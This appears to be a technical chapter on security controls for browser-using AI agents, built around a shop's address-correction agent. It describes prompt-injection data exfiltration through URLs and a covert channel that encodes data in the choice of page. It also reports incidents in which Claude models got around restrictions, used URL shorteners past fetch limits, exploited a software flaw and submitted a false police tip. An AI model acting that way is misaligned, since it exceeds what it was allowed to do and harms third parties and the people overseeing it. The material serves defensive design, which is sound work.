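An agent that only opens pages can still cause harm. The page may contain an injection, and the request for the page can carry data out, because the site receives the full address. If the agent opens `https://parcels.example/track?phone=…`, the site's owner can check the server's log to see whatever the agent put after `phone=`.

An operator can't judge safety from an agent's final answer, because the agent may send out private context without the user noticing. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) put instructions in the titles and descriptions that agents fetch as link previews. In 480 runs with a small model, the agent sent out private context about 89 percent of the time, even when its visible answer looked harmless. Larger models resist such instructions better.

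Product developers have also had to fix leaks of this kind. In July, Willison (2026) described an attack that extracted a user's name, home city and employer through Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic fixed the leak by preventing the tool from following links in pages it had fetched, so attackers could no longer use those links to give it addresses to visit.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a less restrictive approach. ChatGPT checks whether the exact address already appears in an index of public pages. A crawler builds that index without access to anyone's conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If the address isn't in the index, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI considers lists of trusted sites insufficient on their own, partly because trusted sites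 can redirect to other sites and partly because frequent false alarms teach people to click through warnings.

An unlisted address is often harmless. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a car-search link that reveals the user lives in London. Some site owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. OpenAI's later post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url. It shows the user the information that would be sent, or blocks the request, and also covers navigation in OpenAI's Atlas browser.

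The index check leaves a narrow leak, because the choice between public addresses can carry information. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an attacker with 36 indexed pages could assign one to each letter and digit. Choosing one of N pages conveys log₂ N bits, so with 1,024 pages, four visits convey 40 bits, enough for an eleven-digit phone number if the requests arrive in order. The article suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would limit the leak but not remove it. It also notes that Safe Url does not address prompt injection itself, and OpenAI does not claim that it does.

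OpenAI's objection to site lists is strongest for a general assistant, whose users may ask for anything, but the shop's agent has a fixed job. The address of order 4821's page will never be in a public index, so Safe Url would interrupt the agent at every order. A short list of the shop's own hosts would avoid those interruptions, and it works here because the shop already has the data that its own server would receive.

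### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google's browser agent serves the general public, so no one can write its list of allowed sites in advance. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, which Chrome draws up for each task. The agent may receive content from read-only origins, and on read-writable origins it may also click and type. If a user wants a recipe's ingredients delivered, the recipe site can be read-only, but the grocer's site must be read-writable.

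Data can come only from the readable origins and go only to the writable ones, which removes most routes between sites. A user with logins at 40 sites has 40 × 39 = 1,560 such routes. With five readable origins, two of them writable, only 2 × 4 = 8 remain. Any of those eight may still be harmful, and the two sets of origins don't restrict what happens within one origin.

The model that plans the task can propose a new origin but can't add it. A gating function, which receives no untrusted web content, decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. For navigations, the gating function is a variant of Chrome's separate model for checking actions. It must approve a new origin before Chrome adds it and starts loading the page, even when a page starts the navigation itself. Ordinary code then restricts model-generated addresses to known public ones. This matters even for read-only sites,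 because requesting a page sends its address, and any data in it, to the site.

Chrome doesn't show the planning model the content of frames from origins outside the sets, which would have prevented the leak that Wang and colleagues found in summaries. The model also has no direct access to stored passwords. The user must confirm before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password.

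Wanger rules out this kind of second-model judge, but Chrome reduces the risk by keeping page content away from the judge. But relevance is still a matter of judgement, and an attacker can register a domain name that sounds relevant.

The first release was also simpler than the design, tracking only the read-writable set. Parker said Google would tune the system after observing real tasks. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes Chrome as limiting the agent to origins strictly relevant to its task, to protect unrelated sites where the user is logged in. It doesn't mention separate sets for reading and writing.

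### Origin lists in Playwright MCP

Playwright MCP is a server that lets agents control a browser through the Model Context Protocol. Whoever starts the server can give it lists of allowed and blocked origins, and it checks the blocked list first. The lists apply to origins that the browser "may request", which is broader wording than ToolClad's rule on navigation. Unlike a plain domain name, an entry such as `https://admin.shop.example` also specifies the scheme and port.

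Playwright's *Configuration* states that the lists are "not a security boundary". They don't affect redirects, and people can deliberately get around them. The same warning covers the rule that stops the browser from opening local files through `file://` addresses, which have no domain for a list to match. Playwright describes both as conveniences for catching unintended access and advises operators to rely on permissions in the client, the program that connects the agent to the server. An older page, *Networking and Security*, told readers never to browse untrusted content with the tool, because a web page might escape the browser and run code on the machine.

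Playwright MCP can also send traffic through a proxy and block service workers, which together cover much of what the lists miss. The proxy's exemptions need care, because an example on the older page exempts every host ending in `.com`. If the shop used the proxy as its policy check, traffic to a large part of the web would skip that check.

### Fresh profiles and live browsers

A browser profile stores cookies, saved passwords and other settings, so it largely determines whose authority the agent has. ToolClad can launch a new browser or connect to a live one. Playwright MCP offers several choices:

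- An isolated profile exists only in memory and disappears when the browser closes.
- An isolated profile can start from a saved file of cookies, which gives the agent chosen logins and no others.
- A profile stored on disk keeps its logins from one task to the next.
- A browser extension or a CDP connection attaches the agent to a browser that is already running.

Attaching an agent to the user's own browser is convenient because the user is already logged in to their accounts. The agent in ChatGPT Atlas works this way, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that the agent's usefulness makes it a more valuable target. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that an agent running as an extension can't read stored passwords, but can use open logins and have the browser fill in login forms. An injection on one page can then send the agent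 to an unrelated account, such as the user's email. *ceLLMate* (2025) treats this as a main goal of attackers.

OpenClaw recommends a dedicated profile with password managers and synchronisation switched off, since synchronisation could copy the user's data into it. Its extension can limit an agent to selected tabs, but those tabs still share the profile's cookies. For new connections to a personal browser, however, OpenClaw recommends giving the agent access to all ordinary tabs.

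A fresh profile starts with no logins, but if the agent signs in to the admin page through the company's single sign-on, the same login may also open the payroll and email systems. Some internal sites require no login and accept any browser on the office network. A fresh profile also does not protect the computer, so the operator still needs a sandbox. According to *Mind the Web*, agents that run their own clean browser locally often have direct access to the user's files.

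For order 4821, the shop can start an isolated browser profile with one login, to an account that can edit only delivery addresses. Limiting the account matters more than isolating the profile, because the agent can do whatever the login permits on the admin page. When the task ends, the runtime should log out before it closes the browser, because deleting the profile removes only the local copy of the cookie. The server may keep accepting any other copy until the login expires.

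## What an agent may do on a page

The login in the shop's isolated browser profile can edit the delivery address on any order, but nothing else. Suppose the customer who placed order 4821 has five other open orders, some of them gifts for friends. The admin page has two Save buttons. The one beside the address field stores the new address on order 4821, and the one at the foot of the page copies it to all six orders. Browser tools commonly number the elements of a page and let the agent refer to them by number. The agent's whole proposal may therefore be "click element 12", which corrects order 4821, or "click element 27", which also redirects five parcels that the customer never mentioned.

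### The gap between a click and its effect

Element 12 might open a menu on one page and pay an invoice on another. An operator thinks about purchases and addresses, while the tool works with clicks and keystrokes. *ceLLMate*, which presents a sandbox for browser agents, calls this mismatch the "semantic gap". A rule that permits clicks only at position (246, 1023) would be useless, because what occupies that position depends on the site, its current state and the screen's resolution.

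Forbidding a particular command doesn't help much, since an agent can usually reach the same result another way. ceLLMate describes a preliminary experiment in which an agent, blocked from navigating directly to Hacker News, searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. On the shop's page, pressing Enter in the address field may submit the form without a click. Some forms save each field as soon as the user leaves it, so an agent can change the order without clicking Save, and a gate on only the Save buttons wouldn't prevent the change.

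The target of a click can also change after the gate has approved it. If a notice appears at the top of the page, the tool may renumber the elements, and element 12 may then be a different one. A hostile page can cause such a change on purpose, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

To tell element 12 from element 27, a gate therefore needs more information than the command contains. That information could come from the state of the page, the HTTP request that the click produces, a second model that judges the proposal, or a description that the site supplies. The table shows what each check might receive if the agent chose the wrong button:

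| Source of the meaning | What the check might receive for element 27 |
|---|---|
| The page's state | A button named "Save", in a form with the identifier `customer-addresses` |
| The HTTP request | `POST /customers/77/address`, with the new address |
| A second model | The task, and a proposed click on "Save" at `admin.shop.example` |
| A tool that the site declares | A call to `save_address_everywhere`, with the new address |

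### Rules on the state of the page

Browsers build an accessibility tree for screen readers and similar software. It lists the elements of a page with a role (such as button or text field), a name, and states such as "disabled" or "ticked". Many browser tools give the model this tree in place of a screenshot, and a gate can use it too. Before a click, the runtime looks up the element and passes the result to Cedar:

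```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"click",
  resource
)
when {
  context.page.url == "https://admin.shop.example/orders/4821" &&
  context.element.role == "button" &&
  context.element.name == "Save" &&
  context.element.form == "order-address"
};
```

The shop itself would have to add the `page` and `element` values to the context. Both buttons have the role "button" and the name "Save", so only the last condition separates them, and it works only because a developer happened to give the two forms different identifiers. If a redesign renames the form, the rule blocks every correction, which is inconvenient but harmless. It is worse if a redesign keeps the identifier but changes what the button does, because the rule keeps allowing clicks whose effect nobody has reviewed.

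A page-state rule takes effect before any request leaves the browser, and it works without help from the site. It can cover actions that send no request, such as copying text to the clipboard. It can also compare the typed address with the one in the customer's message, if the runtime has kept that message.

Its weakness is that it relies on evidence the page supplies. In HTML, a developer can give a button an accessible name that differs from its visible text, so the tree and the screenshot may disagree. That would be a bug on the shop's own page, but on a stranger's page it could be a deliberate deception, such as a button named "Next" that confirms a payment. Neither the tree nor the screenshot contains the code that runs after the click, and the tree may omit controls that the page draws as a picture.

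Some systems check the expected change as well as the element. Zhou and Zhang describe VeriSafe Agent, which compares the interface changes an action should cause with a logical specification. The shop's specification might require that clicking Save leave the other five orders unchanged. Zhou and Zhang note that such checks require somebody to model the application and the runtime to extract its state correctly. That is feasible for one admin page but not for a general assistant that may open any site.

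The runtime should keep a reference to the element, not just its number, look the element up again immediately before the click, and refuse to click if any value in the rule has changed. This shortens the time between check and click, but the page's own code can still run in between.

### Checking the request that a click produces

*ceLLMate* moves the check to the HTTP request, because a website changes a user's data only after the browser sends it a request. On the shop's page, element 12 sends `POST /orders/4821/address` and element 27 sends `POST /customers/77/address`. The request is the same whether the agent clicks the button or presses Enter, and the check no longer depends on the button's label.

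The gate still has to know what each request does. For this, ceLLMate uses an agent sitemap, a file in which a site's developers list the requests that matter for security and give each one a name. The shop's file, with the policy for this task added, might look like this:

| Request | Name | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /orders/*` | `ViewOrder` | Allow |
| `POST /orders/*/address` | `ChangeOrderAddress` | Allow if the order is 4821 |
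| `POST /customers/*/address` | `ChangeAllAddresses` | Deny |
| `POST /orders/*/refund` | `Refund` | Deny |

An entry can also match the body of a request. The shop would need this if both buttons sent requests to the same address, and the requests differed only in a field such as `apply_to=all`.

Most users won't write policies, so ceLLMate has a language model choose from policies that each site's developers or another trusted party wrote in advance. The model predicts which sites the task needs, then picks the smallest sufficient set of policies for each. It receives the user's task and the policies' descriptions but no web content, so injected text on a page can't influence the choice. The user reviews the chosen policies, which then stay fixed until the user changes them. If the task doesn't name a site, ceLLMate grants no access.

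ceLLMate defines the smallest policy by comparing the sets of actions that policies allow. If policy B allows everything that policy A allows, A grants less privilege. When two policies cover the same action but neither set contains the other, the model has no correct choice, so developers have to design the policies to avoid such cases.

Conditions are harder to enforce than plain permissions because the request doesn't always contain the value the rule checks. In the paper's running example, an agent may place an Amazon order only if the total is under 50 dollars. The total appears on the checkout page but not in the order request, so ceLLMate reads it from the page and stores it until the agent places the order. This brings back some of the fragility of page-state rules, because a redesign can move the total. The paper therefore recommends that developers mark such values with a permanent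 identifier. The stored total can also be out of date if the agent raises a quantity and checks out immediately. To prevent this, ceLLMate delays each action until the effects of the previous one have finished.

### How well ceLLMate works

The developers tested policy selection on 209 tasks for shops, travel sites and sites that host software projects. Adding up their results by model gives these totals:

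| Model | Correct policies, 209 tasks | Correct policies and limits, 32 shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 207 (99.0%) | 31 (96.9%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 204 (97.6%) | 26 (81.3%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 201 (96.2%) | 27 (84.4%) |

Newer models would probably score higher, but the kind of error matters more than these small differences. A missing policy stops the task, so the user finds out, while an extra policy gives the agent authority it doesn't need and the task still succeeds, so only the user's review can catch it. In one case, a model confused a wish list with a shopping cart and chose a policy that let the agent add items to the cart.

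To test enforcement, ceLLMate's developers assumed the agent would pursue an attacker's goals. They wrote 12 browser scripts that carried out such goals directly, such as deleting projects and registering an attacker's key on GitLab, a site for software projects. The user's tasks were only to comment on an issue or upvote it, so the active policies allowed the agent to read and write issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts.

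That test is stricter than one with injected text, because it doesn't rely on the model resisting anything. But each of the 12 goals needed a request that the active policies forbade. A script that posted a fraudulent comment would have succeeded, and *ceLLMate* acknowledges that it does not judge the content of permitted actions. It also does not trace where a value came from. In the shop, the request check would stop element 27 but let the agent save a thief's address on order 4821.

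ceLLMate adds a small delay, generally far shorter than the time an agent spends waiting for its model. A sequence of 11 page loads took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.94 seconds with 100 sitemap entries and 16.02 seconds with 300.

The request check has several gaps of its own:

- **Missing entries.** ceLLMate denies actions on sites unrelated to the task, but if a site's sitemap is incomplete or wrong, protection on that site falls back to what the browser offered before. A shop that adds a bulk-edit feature and forgets the sitemap has an unguarded request. Since the shop controls its own page, it can afford a stricter rule that refuses every unlisted request that changes data.
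- **WebSockets.** Some sites keep a connection open and exchange messages in their own format, for instance in shared documents. ceLLMate doesn't check these messages.
- **Other extensions.** The prototype is a Chrome extension and assumes that no other extension interferes with requests. Building the check into the browser would remove that assumption, but the browser's maker would have to do it.
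- **Upkeep.** The developers wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand, and it covers 51 operations. Each site would need a file like this and somebody to maintain it.

A refusal at this stage also comes after the click. The page may already show the new address even though the server never received it, so the runtime should report the refusal to the agent rather than leave it to infer the result from the screen.

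### A second model that receives only the proposal

Google can't expect every site that Chrome's users visit to provide a sitemap. In Chrome, the model that plans a task reads web pages and proposes actions. According to Parker, a separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and approves or vetoes it. When the critic vetoes an action, it gives the planning model feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can hand the task back to the user. In August 2026, Berschadski described the critic as part of auto browse, Chrome's feature for automating tasks.

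The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content. If text on a recipe page leads the planning model to try to open the user's email, the critic can reject the action without having processed that text. Its main advantage over a page-state rule or a sitemap is that it needs no setup for each site.

With only metadata, the critic knows less, as Parker acknowledges. If the metadata consists of the site's web address and a click on "Save", elements 12 and 27 look identical to the critic, and both fit the task of correcting an address. Showing the critic more of the page would help it distinguish them, but would also give an attacker a way to influence it, since even a button's label is text that somebody on the web wrote. Ordinary code could instead describe the click's effect to the critic, for example "changes the address on six orders", but this would need something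 like ceLLMate's sitemap.

A critic that tests whether an action serves the goal also does not determine whether the agent has permission to take it. Task Shield, a similar system, checks whether an action contributes to the user's task, and Zhou and Zhang treat this as a test of relevance, not a grant of authority. For example, the shop's agent might cancel order 4821, refund it and place it again with the right address. Every step would serve the customer's request, but the agent has no permission to issue refunds.

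Google tests Chrome's defences with automated attacks and measures how often the attacks succeed, but neither Parker nor Berschadski gives the rate. Berschadski's statement that the critic vetoes a hijacked action is therefore best read as a description of the design. The critic and the planning model are both Gemini models, so they may misinterpret a user's request in the same way. Besides the critic, Chrome uses a classifier that checks every page for injected instructions while the planning model works, and Chrome tries to pause for the user's approval before purchases, messages and other consequential actions.

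### Tools that the site declares

WebMCP is a proposed web standard through which a page can offer typed tools to an agent in the browser. Klepper (2026), in *Declarative API*, explains the version for ordinary forms. A developer adds a name and a description to the form, and the browser turns its fields into parameters. The shop could annotate the form that changes one order:

```html
<form toolname="change_address_4821"
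      tooldescription="Change the delivery address on order 4821 only."
      action="/orders/4821/address" method="post">
  <label for="address">New delivery address</label>
  <input id="address" name="address" required>
  <button type="submit">Save</button>
</form>
```

When the agent calls the tool, the browser brings the form into view and fills in the address. A person must then click Save, unless the developer has added the `toolautosubmit` attribute, which submits the form automatically. The gate receives a tool name and a typed argument, much as it does for a one-shot call, and can apply the same kind of rule.

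If the shop annotates only this form, the agent has a tool for correcting one order but no tool for changing six. Element 27 is still on the page, though, and an agent with a general click command can use it. The typed tool therefore limits the agent only if the runtime removes that command on this page. WebMCP signals to the page when an agent triggers a form through a tool, so the page can ask for extra confirmation. The shop shouldn't assume it will get the same signal when an agent clicks the button as a person would.

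Sites write their own tool names and descriptions, and nothing in the annotation ensures that a description matches what the server does. A dishonest shop could offer a tool called `check_delivery_date` that places an order. An honest developer can also carelessly write an ambiguous description, such as "Save the delivery address", which fits both forms on the admin page. The model reads these descriptions, so they are another way to inject text.

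How much this matters depends on who runs the site. The shop's agent is using the shop's own page, so the shop can review each description. On a stranger's site, a runtime can let the agent use the description to choose a tool, but it should base its policy on facts the browser can establish, such as the origin and the data about to be sent. An operator could also review a tool once and refuse it if its declaration changes, as ToolContractGate does for tools on other servers. This check would miss a change in the server's behaviour if the declaration stayed the same.

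Sitemaps raise the same problem, because *ceLLMate* trusts a site's developers to describe the site's requests correctly, arguing that they want to protect their users. That assumption is reasonable when the attacker is an outsider who posts a comment on the site, but much less so when the site itself would profit from an unintended purchase.

When Klepper described the form annotations in May 2026, Chrome offered them as a developer trial, with a link to a notice of intent to experiment more widely. Klepper warned that WebMCP was still under discussion and could change. The example in the documentation gives the first-name and last-name fields the same property name, and many JSON parsers would keep only one of them, so developers should inspect the schema that the browser produces.

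Typed tools also depend on sites adopting them. ceLLMate's developers doubted that most sites would soon offer typed interfaces to agents, noting that most sites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. WebMCP may spread faster than that comparison suggests, because annotating an existing form is much less work than building a separate interface.

### How often injected text succeeds

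The value of these checks depends partly on how often hostile text on a page gets an agent to propose something harmful. Published rates vary with the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. *ceLLMate* reports a rerun of WASP, a public test of browser agents, in which attacks reached their final goal less than 17 percent of the time with OpenAI's o1 and less than 7 percent with four other models. WASP represents a weak attacker because its attack texts don't adapt to the model, and the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

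The number of attempts can matter more than the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1 percent per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Other rates and numbers of attempts give the following results:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
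|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

One comment on a popular page may reach 100 agents in a morning, so an attacker doesn't have to try 100 times against the same agent.

Real attempts are not independent, however. If they were, the 17.8 percent success rate for a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface would have passed 79 percent by the eighth attempt. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, the rate was still slightly below that after 200 attempts, probably because attempts succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and nearly always failed in others. Developers therefore can't predict the rate for 200 attempts from the rate for one, and need to measure both.

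Newer models do far better, but even Claude Opus 5's perfect record in 129 browser scenarios is limited evidence. If those scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet on the web, the true share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds could still be as high as 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They are not a random sample, and the results don't cover attack methods that haven't been found yet. Gray Swan's figure for the same model, 2.0 percent after 15 attempts, corresponds to about 0.13 percent per attempt if the attempts were independent. At that rate, there would be about a 13 percent chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, though the slower growth with Opus 4.6 suggests this estimate is too high.

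Attackers can also make their injected text more effective by refining it, as Wang and colleagues did with software against BrowserOS. A single percentage in a system card is therefore of little use to an operator unless the card also describes the attacker.

To reduce the number of attempts, the shop can limit how many messages each customer may send to the agent. It can also have an employee review the conversation when a click on element 27 is refused. If an attempt still succeeds, its outcome depends on what the gate allows.

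### Harmful actions without an attacker

Agents can also take harmful actions when nobody has attacked them. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real websites and systems:

- Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
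- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It grouped most of the cases under "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that this means working around a restriction instead of stopping when Claude can't complete a task as given.

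The best-known case took place on 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a real case. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Fortune reports a separate case in which Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

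The police first learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, when Anthropic told them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The delay became part of the story, as in Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). The order of Anthropic's review probably explains some of the delay. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests in which internet access was meant to be off. Anthropic later widened the review to runs in which Claude could reach the internet, and looked for severe incidents before minor ones.

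Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably. It says the tools blocked every case in the report, which is a necessary test but an easy one because Anthropic already knew those cases. The company is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and has notified the agencies involved. It is still searching a larger set of transcripts, including some from its own everyday use of Claude. As Rijo points out, the report doesn't say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts were reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate how often Claude acts this way.

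### What a check on each action could have stopped

A gate could have stopped some of these actions with very simple rules. Others would have required knowledge that a gate rarely has:

| Action | Could a check on that action have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Submitting a form instead of stopping first | Yes, by blocking the request that submits the form |
| Sending the false tip | Yes, by blocking all submissions to real sites, but not by testing the tip's truth or relevance |
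| Using shortened web addresses | Yes, by checking every redirect before following it |
| Reaching data behind a token or fee | Only if the gate had a list of permitted requests or knew the site's conditions |
| Running commands through a software flaw | Only if the gate refused every request that was not on such a list |

Whether the false tip would have been blocked depends on the type of check. A page-state rule or a request rule could have blocked the submission without any understanding of murder investigations. A critic that compared the action with the goal might well have approved it, because the goal was to perform an example task on the page, and filling in the form is an obvious one. ceLLMate would have had no sitemap for a randomly selected police site, and its rule for unnamed sites would have refused access, which would also have prevented the agent from doing its assigned job.

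A false tip and a true one use the same form and fields, so no check on the request could have distinguished them. Anthropic could have let the agent read real pages but sent every submission to a copy of the site, which would have kept most of the test's value. The shop could use a practice copy of the admin page in the same way during development.

In the cases involving a token, a fee or a software flaw, the website's own protection had failed or was incomplete. A request that exploits such a weakness may go to a permitted site by a permitted method, so a gate with a general rule would let it through. A list of permitted requests is much stronger here because nobody has to recognise the exploit. But an agent that has to work on arbitrary websites can't have such a list for each one.

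Persistence also makes refusals less final. The gate gives the model a reason for each denial, as OATS requires. This is the right response to an honest mistake, such as picking element 27, because the agent can go back and click element 12. But a persistent agent may use the same feedback to look for a route that the rules don't cover, and a gate that checks each action separately will not take its earlier attempts into account.

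A gate's records could at least have shortened the 81 days. If the runtime had logged every form submission to an outside site in a separate list, someone checking the list each evening could have found the police tip the day Claude sent it.

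## Running scripts in the browser

*ToolClad*'s browser mode has an `execute_js` command that runs JavaScript in the open page. The shop's agent could use it to fill in the new delivery address on order 4821 and submit the form in a single call. If the script included a loop, the same call could change the address on all 291 orders still in the warehouse, because the login in the shop's browser profile can edit the address on any order.

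### What a page script can do

Most web pages contain scripts of their own. A script that an agent supplies normally runs alongside them and can do what they can:

- It can read the whole page, including hidden fields and text that the accessibility tree omits.
- It can send requests to the site, and the browser attaches the user's login cookie. The script can therefore change an address without touching the form or the Save button.
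- It can change what the page displays. After storing a new address, it could put the old one back on the screen, so a later screenshot would mislead both the agent and an employee.
- It can repeat and combine these actions, and wait between them.

PolicyLayer's *javascript_tool*, a risk listing for a command that runs scripts in the browser, says that a script can read the site's stored data and send the browser to another page. The browser component that iii makes for agents includes a script tool, which lets a script wait for an element to appear and save values for the next script.

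The browser still limits what the script can read. The same-origin policy stops it from reading pages on other sites, and a site can mark its login cookie as unreadable to scripts, although the browser still sends the cookie with the script's requests to that site.

### Page scripts, CDP commands and automation code

Agents' browser tools often offer more than page scripts. The table separates three powers that people tend to lump together as "running code in the browser":

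| Power | Where it acts | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Page script | Inside one page | That page and the user's login on its site |
| CDP command | On the browser itself | Other tabs, frames from other sites, protected cookies and network settings |
| Automation code | In a program outside the browser | The browser, plus any files, keys and networks available to that program |

Nous Research's *browser supervisor*, a design for the agent Hermes, explains that a script in the main page can't click, type or run code inside a frame from another site, but a CDP session attached to that frame can.

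Playwright's *Code Execution* distinguishes page scripts from automation code. The `browser_evaluate` tool runs a script inside the page, while `browser_run_code_unsafe` runs code in the Playwright server's own process. Playwright calls the second tool "RCE-equivalent", meaning it's as dangerous as letting somebody run any program on the server's machine. In one example, the code gives a page permission to read the clipboard and then reads it. An ordinary page script can't grant itself that permission.

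Automation code can normally send CDP commands, including `Runtime.evaluate`, which runs JavaScript. According to Scrapfly's copy of the CDP reference, the command runs the code in the inspected page unless the caller names another context. If an operator removes `execute_js` but leaves the agent a tool for raw CDP commands, the agent can still run scripts in the page.

Page scripts can also undo the protections of other tools. Nous Research describes a Hermes tool that fills in saved passwords and card details without putting them into the model's conversation. A script run just afterwards could read the password from the form field and return it to the model. To prevent this, the runtime would need to block scripts until the form is gone.

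### Why one approval covers too much

ToolClad has separate commands for opening an address, typing, submitting a form and extracting text. This lets an operator allow some of them and restrict others. Free code, meaning a script that the agent writes for the occasion, defeats the arrangement in these steps:

1. The gate makes one decision for each interaction, and a call to `execute_js` is one interaction.
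2. A script can open addresses, fill in fields, submit forms and read text.
3. So one approval can cover any number of actions that the operator meant to check separately.
4. The gate could avoid this only by working out, before the script runs, what it will do.
5. No checker can do that correctly for every script.
6. So the gate must either refuse some harmless scripts or allow some harmful ones.

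Step 5 follows from a classic result about computation. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a script will change order 4822. Take any program P that only calculates, and write a script S that runs P and then changes order 4822:

S changes order 4822 ⇔ P eventually finishes

The checker could then tell whether any program P finishes. Turing's work in 1936 implies that no program can do this for every P.

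This proof does not rule out a cautious checker that can analyse a few simple kinds of script and rejects the rest. A time limit also stops programs that would otherwise run forever. The larger practical obstacle is that a script's behaviour depends on the page it finds and the server's replies. If a script follows whatever link appears in the delivery note, a reviewer with the complete code still cannot tell where that link leads.

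Checking the code for suspicious text helps only a little. Forge, a sandbox for generated code, has a validator that rejects several patterns, such as calls that run a string as code, and limits scripts to 64 kilobytes by default. Its developers describe these checks as an extra layer and rely on the isolate for real security. An isolate is a separate instance of the JavaScript engine that runs the code apart from other programs.

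The evidence has the same problem as the approval. If ToolClad counts a script as one interaction, its interaction count rises by one whether the script changed one order or 291.

### Three scripts for the shop

The argument has little force against a fixed script whose author left only a few values open. The shop could write this one:

```js
(orderId, address) => {
  if (location.pathname !== "/orders/" + orderId) {
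    throw new Error("Wrong order page");
  }
  const form = document.getElementById("order-address");
  form.elements.address.value = address;
  form.requestSubmit();
}
```

The agent supplies an order number and an address, and the gate can apply the same Cedar rule as for a one-shot call. Somebody at the shop can review this script's five steps once, which is far easier than judging every script an agent might write. The runtime should pass the two values to the function as data, which CDP allows, and never paste them into the function's code. The brackets in "Flat 2 (rear)" then stay part of the address, so the shop doesn't need to ban special characters.

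What a fixed script does still depends on the page. If a redesign makes the same form update every order, running the script will update every order. A hostile page could also replace standard functions that the script uses, though the shop has little reason to fear that from its own admin page.

Suppose the agent writes a script to extract the order's status. Even if the script is labelled "read-only", it can change the page, because page scripts have no separate permission for reading. CDP has an experimental option that stops a script when the browser can't rule out a side effect. Like the cautious checkers described above, it also stops some harmless scripts. It doesn't limit what a script reads, so it could allow one that returns every customer's telephone number. For extraction, the shop should set in advance which fields the script can return, as well as forbid changes.

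iii deals with reading in a blunter way. A session that the operator starts as read-only rejects every command for running scripts, along with clicks and typing, so nobody has to decide whether a particular script only reads.

Free code can't be checked the way the fixed script can, because the agent chooses the operations, their order and the data. The agent may also make different choices when a customer repeats the same request.

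### The puzzle of `execute_js`

*ToolClad* bans special characters, including brackets of every kind, semicolons and line breaks. Almost every useful script needs at least one of these. The same documentation lists `execute_js` as a built-in browser command but doesn't explain how a script can run under this ban.

`execute_js` might switch the rule off through the optional `sanitize` field in ToolClad's code library. Or browser commands might skip the rule altogether, since Symbi 1.9.1 has one module for browser commands and another for validation. The field and the list of modules aren't enough to tell which explanation, if either, is true.

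An operator can find out by sending two harmless scripts to the installed version:

```js
document.title
document.querySelector("h1").textContent
```

Both scripts read text from the page, but only the second contains brackets. If the first works and the runtime rejects the second as invalid, the ban applies. If both work, at least some scripts with banned characters get through, and the operator should assume the agent can run arbitrary code.

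The ban would be a poor safeguard even if it applied. A script can send the browser to a new address by assigning that address to the page, which in JavaScript needs no brackets. The script could add text from the page to the address and so send that text to another site. Scripts can also carry banned characters in an encoded form that the browser decodes later.

The scope check may also miss an out-of-scope address inside a script. In version 1.9.1, Symbi applied the check to arguments declared as targets or addresses, but this address is part of a longer text. ToolClad's separate list of allowed browser domains would have to block the address when the page tries to open it.

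If `execute_js` accepts arbitrary code, it is an exception to ToolClad's principle that the agent fills in typed values and never writes the command. The contract in ToolClad's documentation declares only the `navigate` command. The shop should likewise leave `execute_js` out of its contract, then check that the runtime rejects calls to it.

### Cloudflare's opposite design

Cloudflare's *Browser* describes `browserTool`, which is designed to have the model write a JavaScript function in each call. The function sends Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) commands through an object named `browser`. The browser stays open between calls, with its tabs and logins, so the agent can return to the same page. The older tools that `browserTool` replaces opened a fresh browser for each call by default.

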